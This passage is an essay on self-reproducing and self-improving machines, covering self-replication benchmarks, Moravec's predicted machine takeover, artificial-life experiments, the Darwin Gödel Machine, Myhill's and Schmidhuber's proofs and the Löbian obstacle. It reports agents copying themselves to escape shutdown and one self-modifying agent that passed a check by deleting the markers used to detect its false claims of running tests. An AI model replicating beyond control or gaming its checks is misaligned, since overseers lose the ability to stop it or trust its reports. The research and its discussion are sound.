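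Allowing ten attempts makes a large difference, because a model that succeeds only 7 percent of the time per attempt has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten. That may be good enough where failure has no consequences, but it is less useful to an agent that somebody might notice and shut down after its first mistake.

The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that success rates on its self-replication tasks rose from under 5 percent in 2023 to over 60 percent in 2025. Each task covers only part of the process. An agent with a 60 percent chance of passing each of four consecutive stages would complete all four about 13 percent of the time. The real odds could be better, because agents can retry, or worse, because real systems have defenders. Both sets of results predate the models of 2026, so they are a poor guide to the limits of present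 systems.

Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai had made a bolder claim in *Frontier AI Systems Have Surpassed the Self-Replicating Red Line* (2024), reporting that agents based on two openly available models created a separate running copy of themselves in 50 and 90 percent of trials. The results differ from those of *RepliBench* largely because the Fudan agents had an easier task. They had access to the model's files on a computer that could already run them, so they did not have to get past anyone's security or find a new machine. The trials show that the models could manage the technical steps of copying, but not that they could spread.

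Pan and colleagues mention von Neumann's posthumous book as an early discussion of machines that copy themselves, but their experiment doesn't depend on it. Black and colleagues give the danger of agents replicating beyond human control as the reason for their tests. In both cases, the hard steps are getting access, paying for computers and avoiding discovery. Von Neumann's machine doesn't need these steps because it is alone on an endless grid with nobody to stop it.

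## Moravec and the evolution of machines

Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), treated self-reproduction and learning as related abilities. In 1961 he added a chapter, "On Learning and Self-Reproducing Machines," to the second edition of *Cybernetics*. When an animal learns, it changes within its own lifetime in response to what happens to it. A species also changes in response to its surroundings, but over many generations, because offspring vary and natural selection keeps some of the differences. Wiener regarded this as a kind of learning by the species.

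A population of self-reproducing machines evolves when some copies differ from their parents, pass on the differences and leave more offspring because of them. This cannot happen if every copy is exact. The machines don't have to learn anything or understand how they work.

Wiener's self-reproducing machine is very unlike von Neumann's. He imagined an electrical device that transforms a signal in some unknown way, and an adjustable device made of standard components. Both receive the same random noise. The adjustable device multiplies the unknown device's output by the output of each of its own components, averages the result over time, and uses the average to set how much that component contributes. For example, if the components' outputs are uncorrelated and each has an average square of 1, an unknown output equal to three times component A's plus twice component B's gives averages of 3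 and 2. The adjustable device then behaves like the unknown one.

This method copies a machine's behavior but not its construction. Somebody has to build the adjustable device beforehand, and its parts can differ from those of the machine it copies. The method uses no tape or constructor. It works by probing a running machine, an approach von Neumann rejected in favor of using a description. Wiener does discuss von Neumann in the chapter, but for his theory of games.

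In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), a book on cybernetics and religion, Wiener again paired machines that learn with machines that reproduce. He defended his looser sense of reproduction by distinguishing a pictorial image, which looks like the original, from an operative image, which does the same work. His main example of learning was Arthur Samuel's draughts program, which learned to beat Samuel. Wiener was interested in what learning and reproduction have in common, and his argument doesn't depend on machines producing ever more intelligent successors.

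### What evolution would need

In a 1949 passage quoted in *From Idea to Reality*, von Neumann called the existence of anything as improbable as an organism "a miracle of the first magnitude". He saw that reproduction makes it less of a miracle, because a single organism can give rise to many.

Selection also lets improvements accumulate one at a time. Suppose a better machine needs five changes, each of which occurs in one copy in a million. All five will occur together in one copy in 10³⁰, which in practice means never. But if each change is useful by itself and spreads through the population before the next one occurs, each will appear after only about a million copies.

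Evolution can make machines more intelligent only if enough variants still work and reproduce, and if these include a series of small steps that leads to greater intelligence. The more intelligent variants must also leave more offspring, over enough generations for the changes to add up.

Von Neumann's machine can vary and still reproduce, because a change to the description of the added component F leaves the builder, copier and controller intact. The physicist Freeman Dyson, also quoted in *From Idea to Reality*, wrote in 1979 that von Neumann considered this the reason biological evolution can continue indefinitely. Organisms can modify and extend their genetic instructions without redesigning their basic biochemistry. But the design does not establish that a series of small changes to F leads to anything more intelligent.

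Selection also doesn't favor intelligence for its own sake. If F plays chess, it will spread only if playing chess gets the machine that carries it more parts or more room. How fast a variant spreads also depends on the length of a generation, which von Neumann left unspecified. A variant that leaves 1 percent more offspring than its rivals, and starts as one in a million, needs about 1,400 generations to become half the population. That takes about 28,000 years for a species that breeds every 20 years, but 16 days for a machine that copies itself in 1,000 seconds, as Drexler imagined.

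### Moravec's takeover

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, predicted in *Mind Children* (1988) that intelligent machines would replace human beings as the bearers of civilisation. He updated the argument in *Robot* (1999). It runs roughly as follows:

1. People inherit both genes and culture, and culture changes much faster.
2. Machines do a growing share of the work of maintaining and extending culture.
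3. Computers will become powerful enough to match the human brain.
4. Machines will then be able to maintain, reproduce and improve themselves without help.
5. Culture will pass from one generation of machines to the next, and people will lose their place to them.

Moravec states the point about heredity most plainly in his 1991 essay *The Universal Robot*. He describes two kinds of inheritance, one carried by DNA and the other by example, language, books and, lately, machines. Few people would dispute this, or that machines carry more of the second kind than they used to.

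For the third step, he compared the human retina with computer programs that detect edges and motion. He estimated that a computer would need a billion calculations per second to match the retina and ten trillion to match the whole brain. He thought average computers in 1991 were a million times too weak for perception and movement. Calculating machines had been improving a thousandfold every twenty years, and at that rate they would improve a millionfold in forty.

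This forecast is about hardware, which also needs suitable programs. Moravec planned to build robots in stages that resemble the evolution of animals. In a discussion published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (1998), he said that early AI researchers had made a "giant mistake" by trying to reproduce conscious thought while ignoring the unconscious skills beneath it. The economist Robin Hanson asked him whether progress depended on the typical researcher's computer. If so, Hanson pointed out, firing most researchers and giving the rest supercomputers could speed it up. This objection is good because it separates the effect of computing power from the effect of people thinking about how to use it.

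Moravec's argument depends mostly on its fourth step. In a passage in organism.earth's *All quotes from Hans Moravec’s*, he writes that machines will eventually handle "their own maintenance, reproduction, and self-improvement without help". Elsewhere in the book he calls the improvement "increasingly rapid". He is claiming that machines will copy themselves, find better designs and do so at a growing pace, but none of these abilities guarantees the others.

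Moravec answers that robots able to do every human job could also do a roboticist's job. This is a reasonable inference, but like Good's argument, it is about design and does not depend on machines reproducing themselves.

The fifth step depends on competition. *AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes Moravec's expectation that machines merely as clever as people would have "enormous advantages in competitive situations". He thought there was little point in resisting, because a culture that stops growing will eventually meet a virus, an asteroid or some other disaster it cannot survive, while one that grows fast enough has some chance of lasting forever. The arithmetic is sound. If the risk of extinction stays at 1 percent per century, the chance of surviving forever is zero, but if growth halves the risk every century, the chance is about 98 percent. This does not show that growth will reduce the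 risk, or that machines rather than people have to do the growing.

In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, a synopsis of *Robot*, Moravec calls the machines "mind children". He says that people should give them every advantage and "bow out" when they can no longer contribute, and he does not think of this as a defeat.

### Blind variation and deliberate design

Moravec uses "evolution" for several processes. When he describes robotics as an imitation of animal evolution, engineers supply the variation by choosing what to try next. When he says that each advance will benefit makers and users, customers do the selecting.

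Moravec's robots also change by learning. In the 1991 essay he imagines a household robot whose program offers several ways to do each step, such as chopping beef with the right hand or the left. If the robot keeps banging its right elbow, a "pain" program lowers the weight of that option, and the robot gradually switches hands. A later model would rehearse the job in simulation first. This resembles selection, but it acts on options inside a single machine, which does not reproduce.

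Only robots that escape human control would evolve as organisms do. Moravec described how this might happen in a prediction recorded by Elon University. A company sends a small "seed colony" of robots into space to build a research station, then goes out of business. The robots carry on unsupervised and become "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". Natural selection could act on such machines, but the company's engineers have already made them superintelligent, so selection would begin only after the improvement that the argument is meant to explain. It might then favor machines that grab material quickly over those that think well.

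Moravec distinguishes design from selection at the end of *Mind Children*, where he takes up the biologist Richard Dawkins's image of evolution as a blind watchmaker and writes that people have gained partial sight and can guide the watchmaker's hand. This makes faster progress plausible, because a designer can aim for a distant goal and accept losses on the way. Blind evolution depends on reproduction and doesn't necessarily lead to intelligence. A designer can aim for intelligence, but must know what to change. Moravec's argument combines the reproduction of blind evolution with the speed of guided improvement, without showing that the same machines will have both.

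### What Moravec took from von Neumann

Moravec's argument seems to owe very little to von Neumann. In *Review of Moravec's Mind Children*, a set of notes on the book's manuscript, an early reader, almost certainly the AI researcher John McCarthy, reminded Moravec that "von Neumann has two n's". The reminder follows a question about where engineers built ENIAC, an early electronic computer, and the reader also complained of "too much computer history". The misspelled name therefore probably came from that history, in which von Neumann appears as a designer of computers, so it would not be a citation of his theory of self-reproduction.

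The passages in which Moravec describes the takeover do not name von Neumann. They don't allude to his design either, since they mention no constructor, tape or copied description. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec traces the beginnings of machine intelligence and cites a 1961 work by Wiener, presumably the second edition of *Cybernetics*, for machines that imitate small nervous systems.

Moravec's argument draws much more on biology than on von Neumann's theory. He took the phrase "genetic takeover" from the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith, who proposed that the first genes were clay crystals and that DNA later replaced them. The idea of two heredities and the sequence from insect-like to human-like robots also come from biology. The dates come from trends in computing power. Von Neumann's theory could have supported the assumption that machines can reproduce, but Moravec hardly needed it because,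 as a roboticist, he already expected robots to run factories.

Moravec's dates also depend on more than the trend in hardware. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, he again expected thousand-dollar computers to reach human-like competence in forty years, but admitted that the mobile household robots he had hoped for in 1988 had not arrived. Companies that sold simple robots that followed prearranged paths had failed because too few customers wanted them. Market selection had stopped that line of development before it could lead to anything better.

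### Artificial life and Lamarck's giraffe

The physicist J. Doyne Farmer and the lawyer Alletta Belin distinguished between the two kinds of evolution. In *Artificial Life* (1990), they predicted that artificial organisms would emerge within fifty to a hundred years and evolve extremely fast. Artificial life was then a new field, the study of man-made systems that behave like living ones.

They credit von Neumann with showing in the late 1940s that self-reproducing machines are possible in principle. They describe both the version with spare parts and the one on a grid, and compare the way a cell reads its DNA to his automaton. This use of the theory is accurate, and it supports the claim that a machine can copy itself.

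The speed comes from Lamarckian evolution. Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, a French naturalist who wrote before Darwin, believed that animals pass on characteristics they acquire during their lives, so a giraffe that stretches its neck has longer-necked offspring. Organisms don't generally evolve this way, but culture does, because people can teach what they have learned. Farmer and Belin argue that the bodies of artificial organisms could also evolve this way. In their version, the giraffe realises that a longer neck would be useful and edits its offspring's genes to produce one.

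In their history, evolution speeds up three times. Self-reproduction allowed patterns to pass from the past to the future, culture allowed people to pass on what they had learned, and artificial life would allow organisms to redesign themselves. Von Neumann's theory concerns the first of these. The forecast of extremely rapid change depends on the third, which requires an organism to know which gene to edit.

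Farmer and Belin recognised this difficulty. They wrote that the limit in biology was understanding the language of the genome well enough to predict what a change would do, and that the limit in computing was software. They estimated that the brain had 10¹⁰ neurons, each handling 100 bits per second, and expected computers to match it by about 2025. If their estimate was wrong by a factor of 1,000, the date would move by only twenty years, because computing power was growing a thousandfold in that time. They had no comparable growth rate for software, which they thought needed fundamental breakthroughs, including programs that could write other programs.

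Farmer and Belin also acknowledged that self-reproducing patterns evolved poorly. The slightest change destroyed most of them, and the sturdier ones had stayed fairly simple. Computer viruses evolved mainly because people rewrote them. They said that finding robust patterns that could still become more complex was probably the central problem of the field.

### Do self-reproducing programs keep evolving?

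The mathematician Nils Aall Barricelli was the first to try. He began with a row of squares on graph paper and wrote whole numbers in some of them. At each step a number *n* copied itself *n* squares to the right, or to the left if it was negative. When two numbers would have landed in the same square, a different number appeared there, which served as a mutation. The numbers reproduced, varied and adapted to their surroundings, but Barricelli complained that they would "never become anything more complex than plain numbers".

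Barricelli then changed the rule so that a number could reproduce only with the help of another number nearby. In 1953 he ran this version at night on the computer that von Neumann's group had built in Princeton. Groups of numbers formed that could reproduce only together, and some repaired damage or lived as parasites on others. According to *From Idea to Reality*, later groups survived better than earlier ones when Barricelli made them compete.

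In 1960 Barricelli made the groups of numbers play a simple game called Tac Tix for disputed squares. Play improved in several runs, though the results were inconsistent, and in one run a parasite disrupted further progress. The experiments suggest that copying and inherited mutation aren't enough to improve skill, and that skill improves when survival depends on it. They also show that such progress can be narrow, because Barricelli chose the game and fixed how the numbers would be read as moves.

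Tierra, which the biologist Thomas Ray built around 1990, began with an 80-instruction program that copied itself in a computer's memory. Ray introduced random errors, and when the memory filled up, the system removed mainly the oldest and most faulty programs. Parasites of 45 instructions soon appeared that used their neighbors' copying instructions instead of carrying their own. Hosts evolved resistance to the parasites, and other programs evolved to exploit them. Nobody designed these adaptations, but much of the improvement consisted of copying faster with fewer instructions, and one self-copying program had only 22. Novelty did not continue to increase as it has in nature.

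Self-reproducing patterns in cellular automata also evolved to be smaller. *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata* (2024), a review of the field, places Langton's loop in the third generation of these patterns, counting von Neumann's as the first. Langton's loop only copies itself, but in the late 1990s Hiroki Sayama changed its rules so that collisions could alter loops and the loops could pass on the changes. Smaller loops reproduced faster and took over.

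Selection can favor more complicated programs if somebody rewards what they do. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Complex Features* (2003), Richard Lenski and colleagues used Avida, a descendant of Tierra in which programs receive extra running time for performing logical operations. The hardest operation compares two numbers bit by bit and identifies where they agree. It evolved in 23 of 50 populations when simpler operations were also rewarded, and in none of 50 when only the hardest was. This is strong evidence that evolution can assemble a complicated ability from simple ones. It also confirms that evolution needs a path of useful steps, which the experimenters had laid out here.

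*Computational Life* (2024), by Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, describes an experiment that started with 131,072 short programs of random bytes rather than with a self-reproducing program. In each round the computer joined the programs in pairs, ran each pair as a single program that could rewrite itself, and then separated them. In about 40 percent of runs, programs that copied themselves appeared and took over within 16,000 rounds, although the experiment included no reward for copying.

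The emergence of self-copying programs bears on how self-reproduction could begin without a designer, a question von Neumann set aside. Copying could arise fairly easily in this language because two of its ten instructions copy a byte from one place to another. When the same team tried another simple language, no self-copying programs emerged. Their appearance in the first language also does not establish that such programs will become steadily more capable.

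In *What Is Intelligence?* (2025), Agüera y Arcas builds on the experiment and relies openly on von Neumann. He argues that life has been a form of computation from the start, because an organism that reproduces needs instructions and something to carry them out. He also argues that complexity grows mainly when existing replicators combine, much as Barricelli's numbers did, rather than through small mutations. Von Neumann's design shows that a machine organised like a computer can reproduce, but not that everything that reproduces must be organised that way. Langton's loop, for example, reproduces without a general-purpose computer. The book's account of intelligence depends on further arguments about prediction and cooperation that von Neumann did not make.

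### Agents that rewrite their own code

McMullin concluded in 1992 that knowledge grows only by trying out unjustified variations and keeping those that survive. He suggested that true artificial intelligence might require the spontaneous origin of artificial life. Language models have since learned to write working software through training, without a population of self-reproducing programs, which makes his suggestion much less likely to be true. Researchers have now used such models to generate the variations in an evolutionary process.

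The best-known example is the *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), by Jenny Zhang and colleagues. It is named after the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which would change itself only after proving that the change was useful, but it uses a test instead of a proof.

Their system keeps an archive of coding agents, each consisting of a language model and the program that controls how it works. It picks an agent from the archive, favoring those with high scores and few offspring. A language model examines where that agent failed and proposes an improvement, and the agent then edits a copy of its own program to make the change. The new version takes a programming test, and if it can still edit code, it joins the archive. Weaker agents are worth keeping because a better one may descend from them.

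After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software, had risen from 20 to 50 percent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The useful changes included better tools for editing files and generating several solutions, then choosing among them.

The language models did not change, so all the improvement came from the program around them. The tests and the rules for choosing parents also stayed fixed. Within those limits, the system found better descriptions of part of itself, which goes beyond anything in von Neumann's design. When Zhang and colleagues had the original agent make all the changes, the system did worse. This is modest evidence that improved agents were better at making improvements, but a rise in scores over 80 rounds does not show that the gains were speeding up.

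None of this is self-reproduction in von Neumann's sense, because the agent doesn't build the computer or the language model that its offspring need. As in livestock breeding, an agent leaves descendants because it scores well on an outside test, not because it is good at reproducing.

An agent can also pass an outside test without making the improvement the test was meant to measure. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to make an agent less likely to claim that it had run tests when it had not. One version achieved a perfect score by removing the markers that the scoring program used to detect false claims.

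Wenyi Wang and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, reported in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2025) that an agent's own test score can also be a poor guide to how well its descendants will do. They therefore judged an agent by the results of its whole line of descent. *Hyperagents* (2026), by Zhang and colleagues, describes a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine in which an agent can rewrite the code that proposes changes, and so alter how it improves itself. The researchers still supply the language model and the tests used to decide whether a change was an improvement.

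## Proofs that a machine can build a better one

The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps a change to an agent's program if the new version does well enough on a test. A proof would be stronger because it covers every case, not only those tested. John Myhill, a logician, used a proof to connect self-reproduction with improvement. His paper *The Abstract Theory of Self-Reproduction* (1964) describes a machine that builds a successor able to prove more theorems than it can, which builds a better one in turn, without end. The proof depends on a theorem that the logician Stephen Kleene published in 1938, ten years before von Neumann's Pasadena lecture.

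### A program that can use its own text

Kleene's second recursion theorem allows a programmer to include the step "obtain the complete text of this program" in any program, even one that cannot read its own file. An English instruction shows how this is possible:

Print the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following phrase twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

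Anyone who follows the instruction writes out the same line. The quoted phrase has the same double use as von Neumann's tape.

The formal version numbers all possible programs and writes φₙ for the function that program *n* computes. Let *h* be any computable rule that turns each program number into another. Then there is some *n* for which φₙ and φ_h(n) are the same function, so applying the rule to that program leaves its behavior unchanged. The proof in *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points* runs each program on its own number:

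1. Given a program *m*, run *m* on the number *m*, apply *h* to the result, and run the program with that new number. A computable function *s* gives the number of a program, *s*(*m*), that does all this.
2. Since *s* is computable, some program computes it. Call that program *t*. Running *t* on its own number gives *s*(*t*).
3. Now use *t* as the *m* of step 1. Program *s*(*t*) behaves like program *h*(*s*(*t*)), so *s*(*t*) is the *n* we wanted.

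Self-reproduction follows if *h* turns each number *y* into a program that prints *y* whatever its input. By the theorem, some program *n* behaves like *h*(*n*), so it prints *n*, its own number.

Logicians often present Kleene's second recursion theorem as the essence of von Neumann's machine. Moschovakis (2010), in *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem*, begins a survey of the theorem's uses with self-reproducing Turing machines. Moss, in *Recursion Theorems and Self-Replication Via Text Register Machine Programs*, proves the theorem by writing explicit programs. But the theorem supplies only the description, not the universal constructor that builds a machine from it.

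Kleene's theorem also lets a program use its own text to print an altered version of itself. For example, a program can contain the number 1 and print its own text with that number increased by one. The output is a program that contains 2, which prints a program that contains 3, and so on forever. The programmer planned how each program in the series differs from its parent.

### An endless line of theorem provers

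Myhill's result applies this kind of planned change to what each machine can prove. He showed that there is a machine with an endless line of descendants, each built by the one before. Each descendant can prove every theorem its parent can, and at least one that its parent cannot.

For example, let T₀ be a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, and let M₀ be a machine that prints their consequences one after another. It starts from the axioms, applies the rules of logic in every possible way, and never stops. It eventually prints that 2 + 2 = 4 and that there are infinitely many primes.

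A theory is consistent if no proof from its axioms ends in a contradiction such as 0 = 1. The consistency of T₀ can be written as a statement about whole numbers, because a number can encode a proof and simple arithmetic can check it. But M₀ never prints this statement, because Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem (1931) shows that a consistent theory of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

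So let T₁ be T₀ plus the statement that T₀ is consistent. Let T₂ be T₁ plus the statement that T₁ is consistent, and continue in the same way. For each number *k*, the machine Mₖ has two jobs:

1. Print the theorems of Tₖ, one after another.
2. Obtain its own text, replace *k* with *k* + 1, and build the machine that this new text describes.

The recursion theorem guarantees that such a program exists. M₁ proves everything that M₀ proves, and also that T₀ is consistent, which M₀ cannot prove. M₂ has the same advantage over M₁.

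The example needs a little more than the consistency of T₀. If we add to the standard axioms the false statement that they are inconsistent, the resulting theory is consistent, because by Gödel's theorem the axioms cannot refute that statement. But a machine that started from this theory would build a successor with contradictory axioms. The successor could prove every statement, including 0 = 1, so it would prove more than its parent but be worthless. This cannot happen if the axioms of T₀ are all true of the whole numbers. True axioms cannot lead to a contradiction, so the statement that they are consistent is also true, and the next theory again has only true axioms.

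### Improvement by a fixed rule

Von Neumann's constructor has to be given a description of the machine it builds, whereas M₀ writes the description of its successor itself. It does this with a rule supplied by its designer, who worked out that adding a statement of consistency makes a theory stronger. Every machine in the line applies this rule by raising one number. The thousandth machine has no better method of improving a theorem prover than the first, so M₀ does not show that a machine can itself find the description of a more intelligent machine.

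The designer could have replaced the whole line of machines with a single program that prints some theorems of T₀, then some of T₀ and T₁, then some of T₀, T₁ and T₂, and so on. This program eventually prints everything that any machine in the line will ever prove, so it outdoes all of them from the start. The line improves without end only because each machine uses just one step of a procedure that was complete at the start.

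The new ability is also not very broad. M₁ has one extra axiom and its consequences. Some of these may interest mathematicians, but they don't help with recognising a face or designing a computer. A machine that prints theorems in a fixed order is also a poor problem solver, because the answer to a particular question may take an enormous time to appear.

The theorem doesn't give a rate of improvement either. A stronger theory can make proofs shorter. Logicians have shown that, for any computable function chosen in advance, some theorems of T₀ have proofs in T₁ that are shorter by more than that function. But this doesn't help Mₖ build its successor faster, because Mₖ edits a number instead of searching for a proof, and the edit takes about as long in every generation.

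Readers of von Neumann could easily have found Myhill's paper. Burks reprinted it in 1970 in *Essays on Cellular Automata*, and research on self-reproduction still cites it. For example, *Construction Theory, Self-Replication, and the Halting Problem* lists it along with von Neumann's 1948 lecture and posthumous book. Writers on runaway AI seem to have taken much less notice of it. Yampolskiy does not include Myhill among the forerunners he quotes at the start of his paper. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) uses Kleene's theorem to connect von Neumann's threshold to self-improvement, which is close to what Myhill did, but does not mention him when introducing the connection.

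Writers who cite von Neumann to answer the objection that a machine can never build one better than itself would have done better to cite Myhill. Unlike von Neumann's complexity threshold, Myhill's result is a theorem, and it uses "better" in an exact sense. One machine is better than another if it can prove all of the other's theorems and more. The series of machines, each building a better one, also has no end. However, Myhill's result is no better than von Neumann's as support for a forecast of accelerating progress. Its precision makes it easier to see that the proof is about neither speed nor general intelligence.

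### Schmidhuber's Gödel machine

Myhill's machines make the same change whether or not it is useful. In 2003 Schmidhuber described a machine that would change itself only after proving that the change was worthwhile. According to *Gödel Machines*, the machine starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its complete initial program and a utility function, which scores how well it is doing. Part of the program searches for proofs while the rest works on the task. When the search finds a proof that a rewrite would raise the expected score, the machine makes the rewrite. It can change any part of itself, including the proof search.

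Some improvements are easy to prove. Suppose a program adds the whole numbers from 1 to *n* one at a time, and its rewrite uses the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2 instead. For *n* equal to a million, this replaces nearly a million additions with one addition, one multiplication and one division. Both methods give 1 when *n* is 1. If they give the same result for some *n*, they also do for *n* + 1, because adding *n* + 1 to *n*(*n* + 1)/2 gives (*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)/2. So they always give the same result, and the formula is faster for all large *n*.

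Schmidhuber claims that any rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, not just better than small variations on the present program, because the machine must first prove that making this rewrite now is better than continuing to search for another. But if the axioms misdescribe the hardware, or the score rewards the wrong thing, the machine can prove that a harmful change is useful.

Finding the proofs is a much bigger problem. The machine tries out programs that generate proofs. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, programs of 100 bits, and trying them all at a billion a second would take about 40 trillion years. A program that generates a proof about realistic software might well need far more than 100 bits. Yampolskiy calls this kind of search theoretically optimal but "not computationally feasible in practice".

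Schmidhuber's partial answer is that the machine can speed up its own proof search once it has proved that some change to the search is worthwhile. But the original, slow search has to find that proof.

Many useful changes may have no proof. Whether a new program for recognising animals in photographs is better than the old one depends on which photographs people will take, so a proof would need axioms that describe the world outside the machine well. Researchers instead run both programs on a few thousand pictures and count the mistakes.

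Kleene's theorem also implies a limit. Suppose a checker could always determine whether a new program would beat the present one at some task. A programmer could then write a program that obtains its own text and gives it to the checker. This program would do the task badly if the checker predicted an improvement, and otherwise run a method already known to be better than the present one. The checker would be wrong either way, so it cannot exist. This is a case of Rice's theorem. Jiang Zhang and colleagues likewise conclude that improvement is undecidable in general.

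Improvement is still possible, and it can even be verified in particular cases, as the adding program shows. A checker can be reliable if it sometimes returns no answer, and the Gödel machine works this way. It makes only changes that it can prove useful, so it misses useful changes for which it can find no proof. If it never finds a proof, it runs its initial program forever.

In practice, researchers have mostly given up on proof. Yampolskiy reports that Eric Nivel and Kristinn Thórisson think experiment is the only workable way for a system to reprogram itself. Jiang Zhang and colleagues observe that recent systems replace Schmidhuber's proofs with statistical estimates and test scores.

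### Can a machine trust its successor?

M₀ builds M₁ without a proof that M₁ is sound. It cannot even prove that M₁'s axioms are consistent, because they include its own axioms, and M₀ cannot prove its own consistency. The missing proof does no harm in Myhill's example, where the designer has chosen true axioms. It matters more for a machine that should build a successor only if it can prove that the successor's conclusions will be true. "Trust" here means having such a proof.

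The obstacle is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let T be a theory of arithmetic like the ones above, and S any statement. If T proves "if T proves S, then S is true", then T proves S. Together, the statements of this quoted form amount to the claim that everything T proves is true, but T can prove them only for each S that it proves anyway.

Suppose a machine runs a chemical plant and opens a valve only after proving in T that this is safe. Before it hands the plant over to a faster successor that also reasons in T and follows the same rule, it has to prove that if the successor finds a proof that opening valve 7 is safe, then opening valve 7 really is safe. By Löb's theorem, it can prove this only if it can already prove that opening valve 7 is safe. The machine would therefore have to settle every decision in advance, which would leave little need for a successor.

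Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this difficulty the Löbian obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). A machine can avoid it by choosing a successor that reasons in a weaker theory. Suppose theories are numbered from 0 to 100, and each one above theory 0 can prove that the conclusions of the theory just below it are true. A machine that reasons in theory 100 can approve a successor that uses theory 99, which can approve one that uses theory 98. After a hundred handovers, the latest machine uses theory 0 and cannot approve a successor. Myhill's machines become stronger with each generation instead of weaker because they don't have to prove that their successors' conclusions are true.

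Alexander (2020), in *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law*, proves the same trade-off for idealised machines that know only truths and all the logical consequences of what they know. His measure of intelligence uses a family of programs. A program belongs if everything it prints also belongs. A program that stops without printing anything therefore belongs, and it has rank 0. One that prints only that program has rank 1, one that prints only the rank 1 program has rank 2, and so on. A program that runs forever, printing one program of every finite rank, has rank ω, the first infinite ordinal (the ordinals extend 0, 1, 2, … to infinite numbers). A machine's score is the smallest ordinal greater than the ranks of all the programs it knows to be in the family.

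Suppose machine X builds machine Y, knows Y's code, and knows that Y knows only truths. From the code, X can write a program P that prints every program Y would ever identify as a member of the family. X then knows that everything P prints is in the family, and therefore that P is too. But P has a higher rank than anything it prints, so X's score is higher than Y's. The scores therefore keep falling along a line of such machines, and since a falling sequence of ordinals always ends, no line can go on forever.

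This doesn't contradict Myhill's theorem, because M₀ knows the code of M₁ but not that M₁ proves only truths. Together, the two results suggest that a lone machine of this idealised kind can have a successor it fully trusts or one that knows more mathematics of the relevant sort, but not both.

The choice may matter less than it seems to. Alexander points out that Y could be so much faster than X that it would be more useful in practice, and that a machine can be good at solving problems but poor at ordinals. The limit on the number of generations is also very loose. If the first machine in a line scores ω, the second must have a finite score, but that score could be a million, which leaves room for a million more generations. Two parents that trust each other can avoid the theorem by each writing part of the child's code and keeping it secret from the other. Alexander therefore suggests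 that limiting the variety of AI systems might limit how far they can reproduce. This suggestion seems to rely too heavily on an assumption of perfect logical knowledge, which no real system has.

Other answers weaken the demand for proof. Logicians have constructed endless descending sequences of theories, which could in principle let each machine trust the next forever, but Alexander notes that these constructions need weaker languages than his machines use. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes a method that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes. Over time, its confidence in its own future estimates comes to roughly match their reliability. Löb's theorem doesn't forbid this, because it involves no proof of soundness. The method is far too slow to use, and its guarantees hold only in the long run.

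Engineers trust software without such proofs. They test it, give it limited powers at first and keep the old version in case the new one fails. The Löbian obstacle is a problem for machines that require proof, so it is better evidence of how much certainty a self-improving system can have than of whether it can improve.

### A threshold for introspection

Jiang Zhang and colleagues have made the most direct recent attempt to apply von Neumann's threshold to AI. They propose that a language model can keep improving itself without outside help only above a threshold of "introspection", the ability to simulate its own workings and choose what to change. Below that threshold, improvement remains partial, depends on people, or decays. They use Kleene's theorem to construct a program that simulates its own source code and can modify any part of it. They argue that this program is equivalent, in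 a sense they define, to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine.

The construction shows that a program can have complete access to itself. It gives weaker support for a threshold, and Zhang and colleagues call introspection only a "candidate necessary condition". They think present models have only partial introspection, but they say this is an assessment of how the models work and does not follow from Kleene's theorem alone.

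Zhang and colleagues cite, as evidence of decay, experiments in which models that revised their own answers stopped improving after a few rounds, or got worse when they had no outside feedback. The experiments date from 2023 and 2024, so they are weak evidence about newer models. Zhang and colleagues also cite model collapse, the loss of variety in models trained on the output of earlier models. But they concede that this would harm even a system with a perfect model of itself, so it isn't evidence that a lack of introspection causes the decay.

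One suggestion is that von Neumann's threshold could now be given a number, the length of the shortest description of a self-reproducing machine. *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (2026) objects that a short description may just be a program that searches for a suitable machine. It proposes instead measuring the length of the shortest proof that some machine of the right kind goes on producing copies forever. Running a machine can confirm that it has made ten thousand copies, but only a proof can establish that it will keep making copies forever, and a search cannot replace that proof. This measure would make one of von Neumann's vague ideas more exact, though only for reproduction.

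Kleene's theorem gives a program only its own text. A language model allowed to read the file of its own weights has a complete description of its learned part, just as von Neumann's machine has a complete tape. But the file contains billions of numbers, with no indication of which ones to change.

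## When improvement accelerates

Even if a machine works out what to change and builds a better successor, which can then do the same, each step need not make the next one faster or larger. When every machine improves on its maker, progress can still stall within a few generations, continue steadily for centuries or accelerate sharply within a few years, depending on how large each gain is and how long it takes.

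### Three lines of improving machines

Let a machine's capability be a number that measures how good it is at designing its successor. The first machine has a capability of 1, and it spends a year designing a second machine that is 10 percent better. The line could then continue in at least three ways:

- Shrinking gains: the next gain is 5 percent, then 2.5 percent, and so on, with each generation taking a year.
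- Steady gains: every gain is 10 percent, and every generation takes a year.
- Steady gains with faster generations: every gain is 10 percent, and a machine that is 1.1 times as capable needs only 1/1.1 of the time to design the next.

The table gives the capability of the latest finished machine:

| Time since the start | Shrinking gains | Steady gains | Steady gains, faster generations |
|---|---|---|---|
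| 1 year | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 5 years | 1.21 | 1.61 | 1.77 |
| 10 years | 1.21 | 2.59 | 10.8 |
| 10.9 years | 1.21 | 2.59 | 107 |
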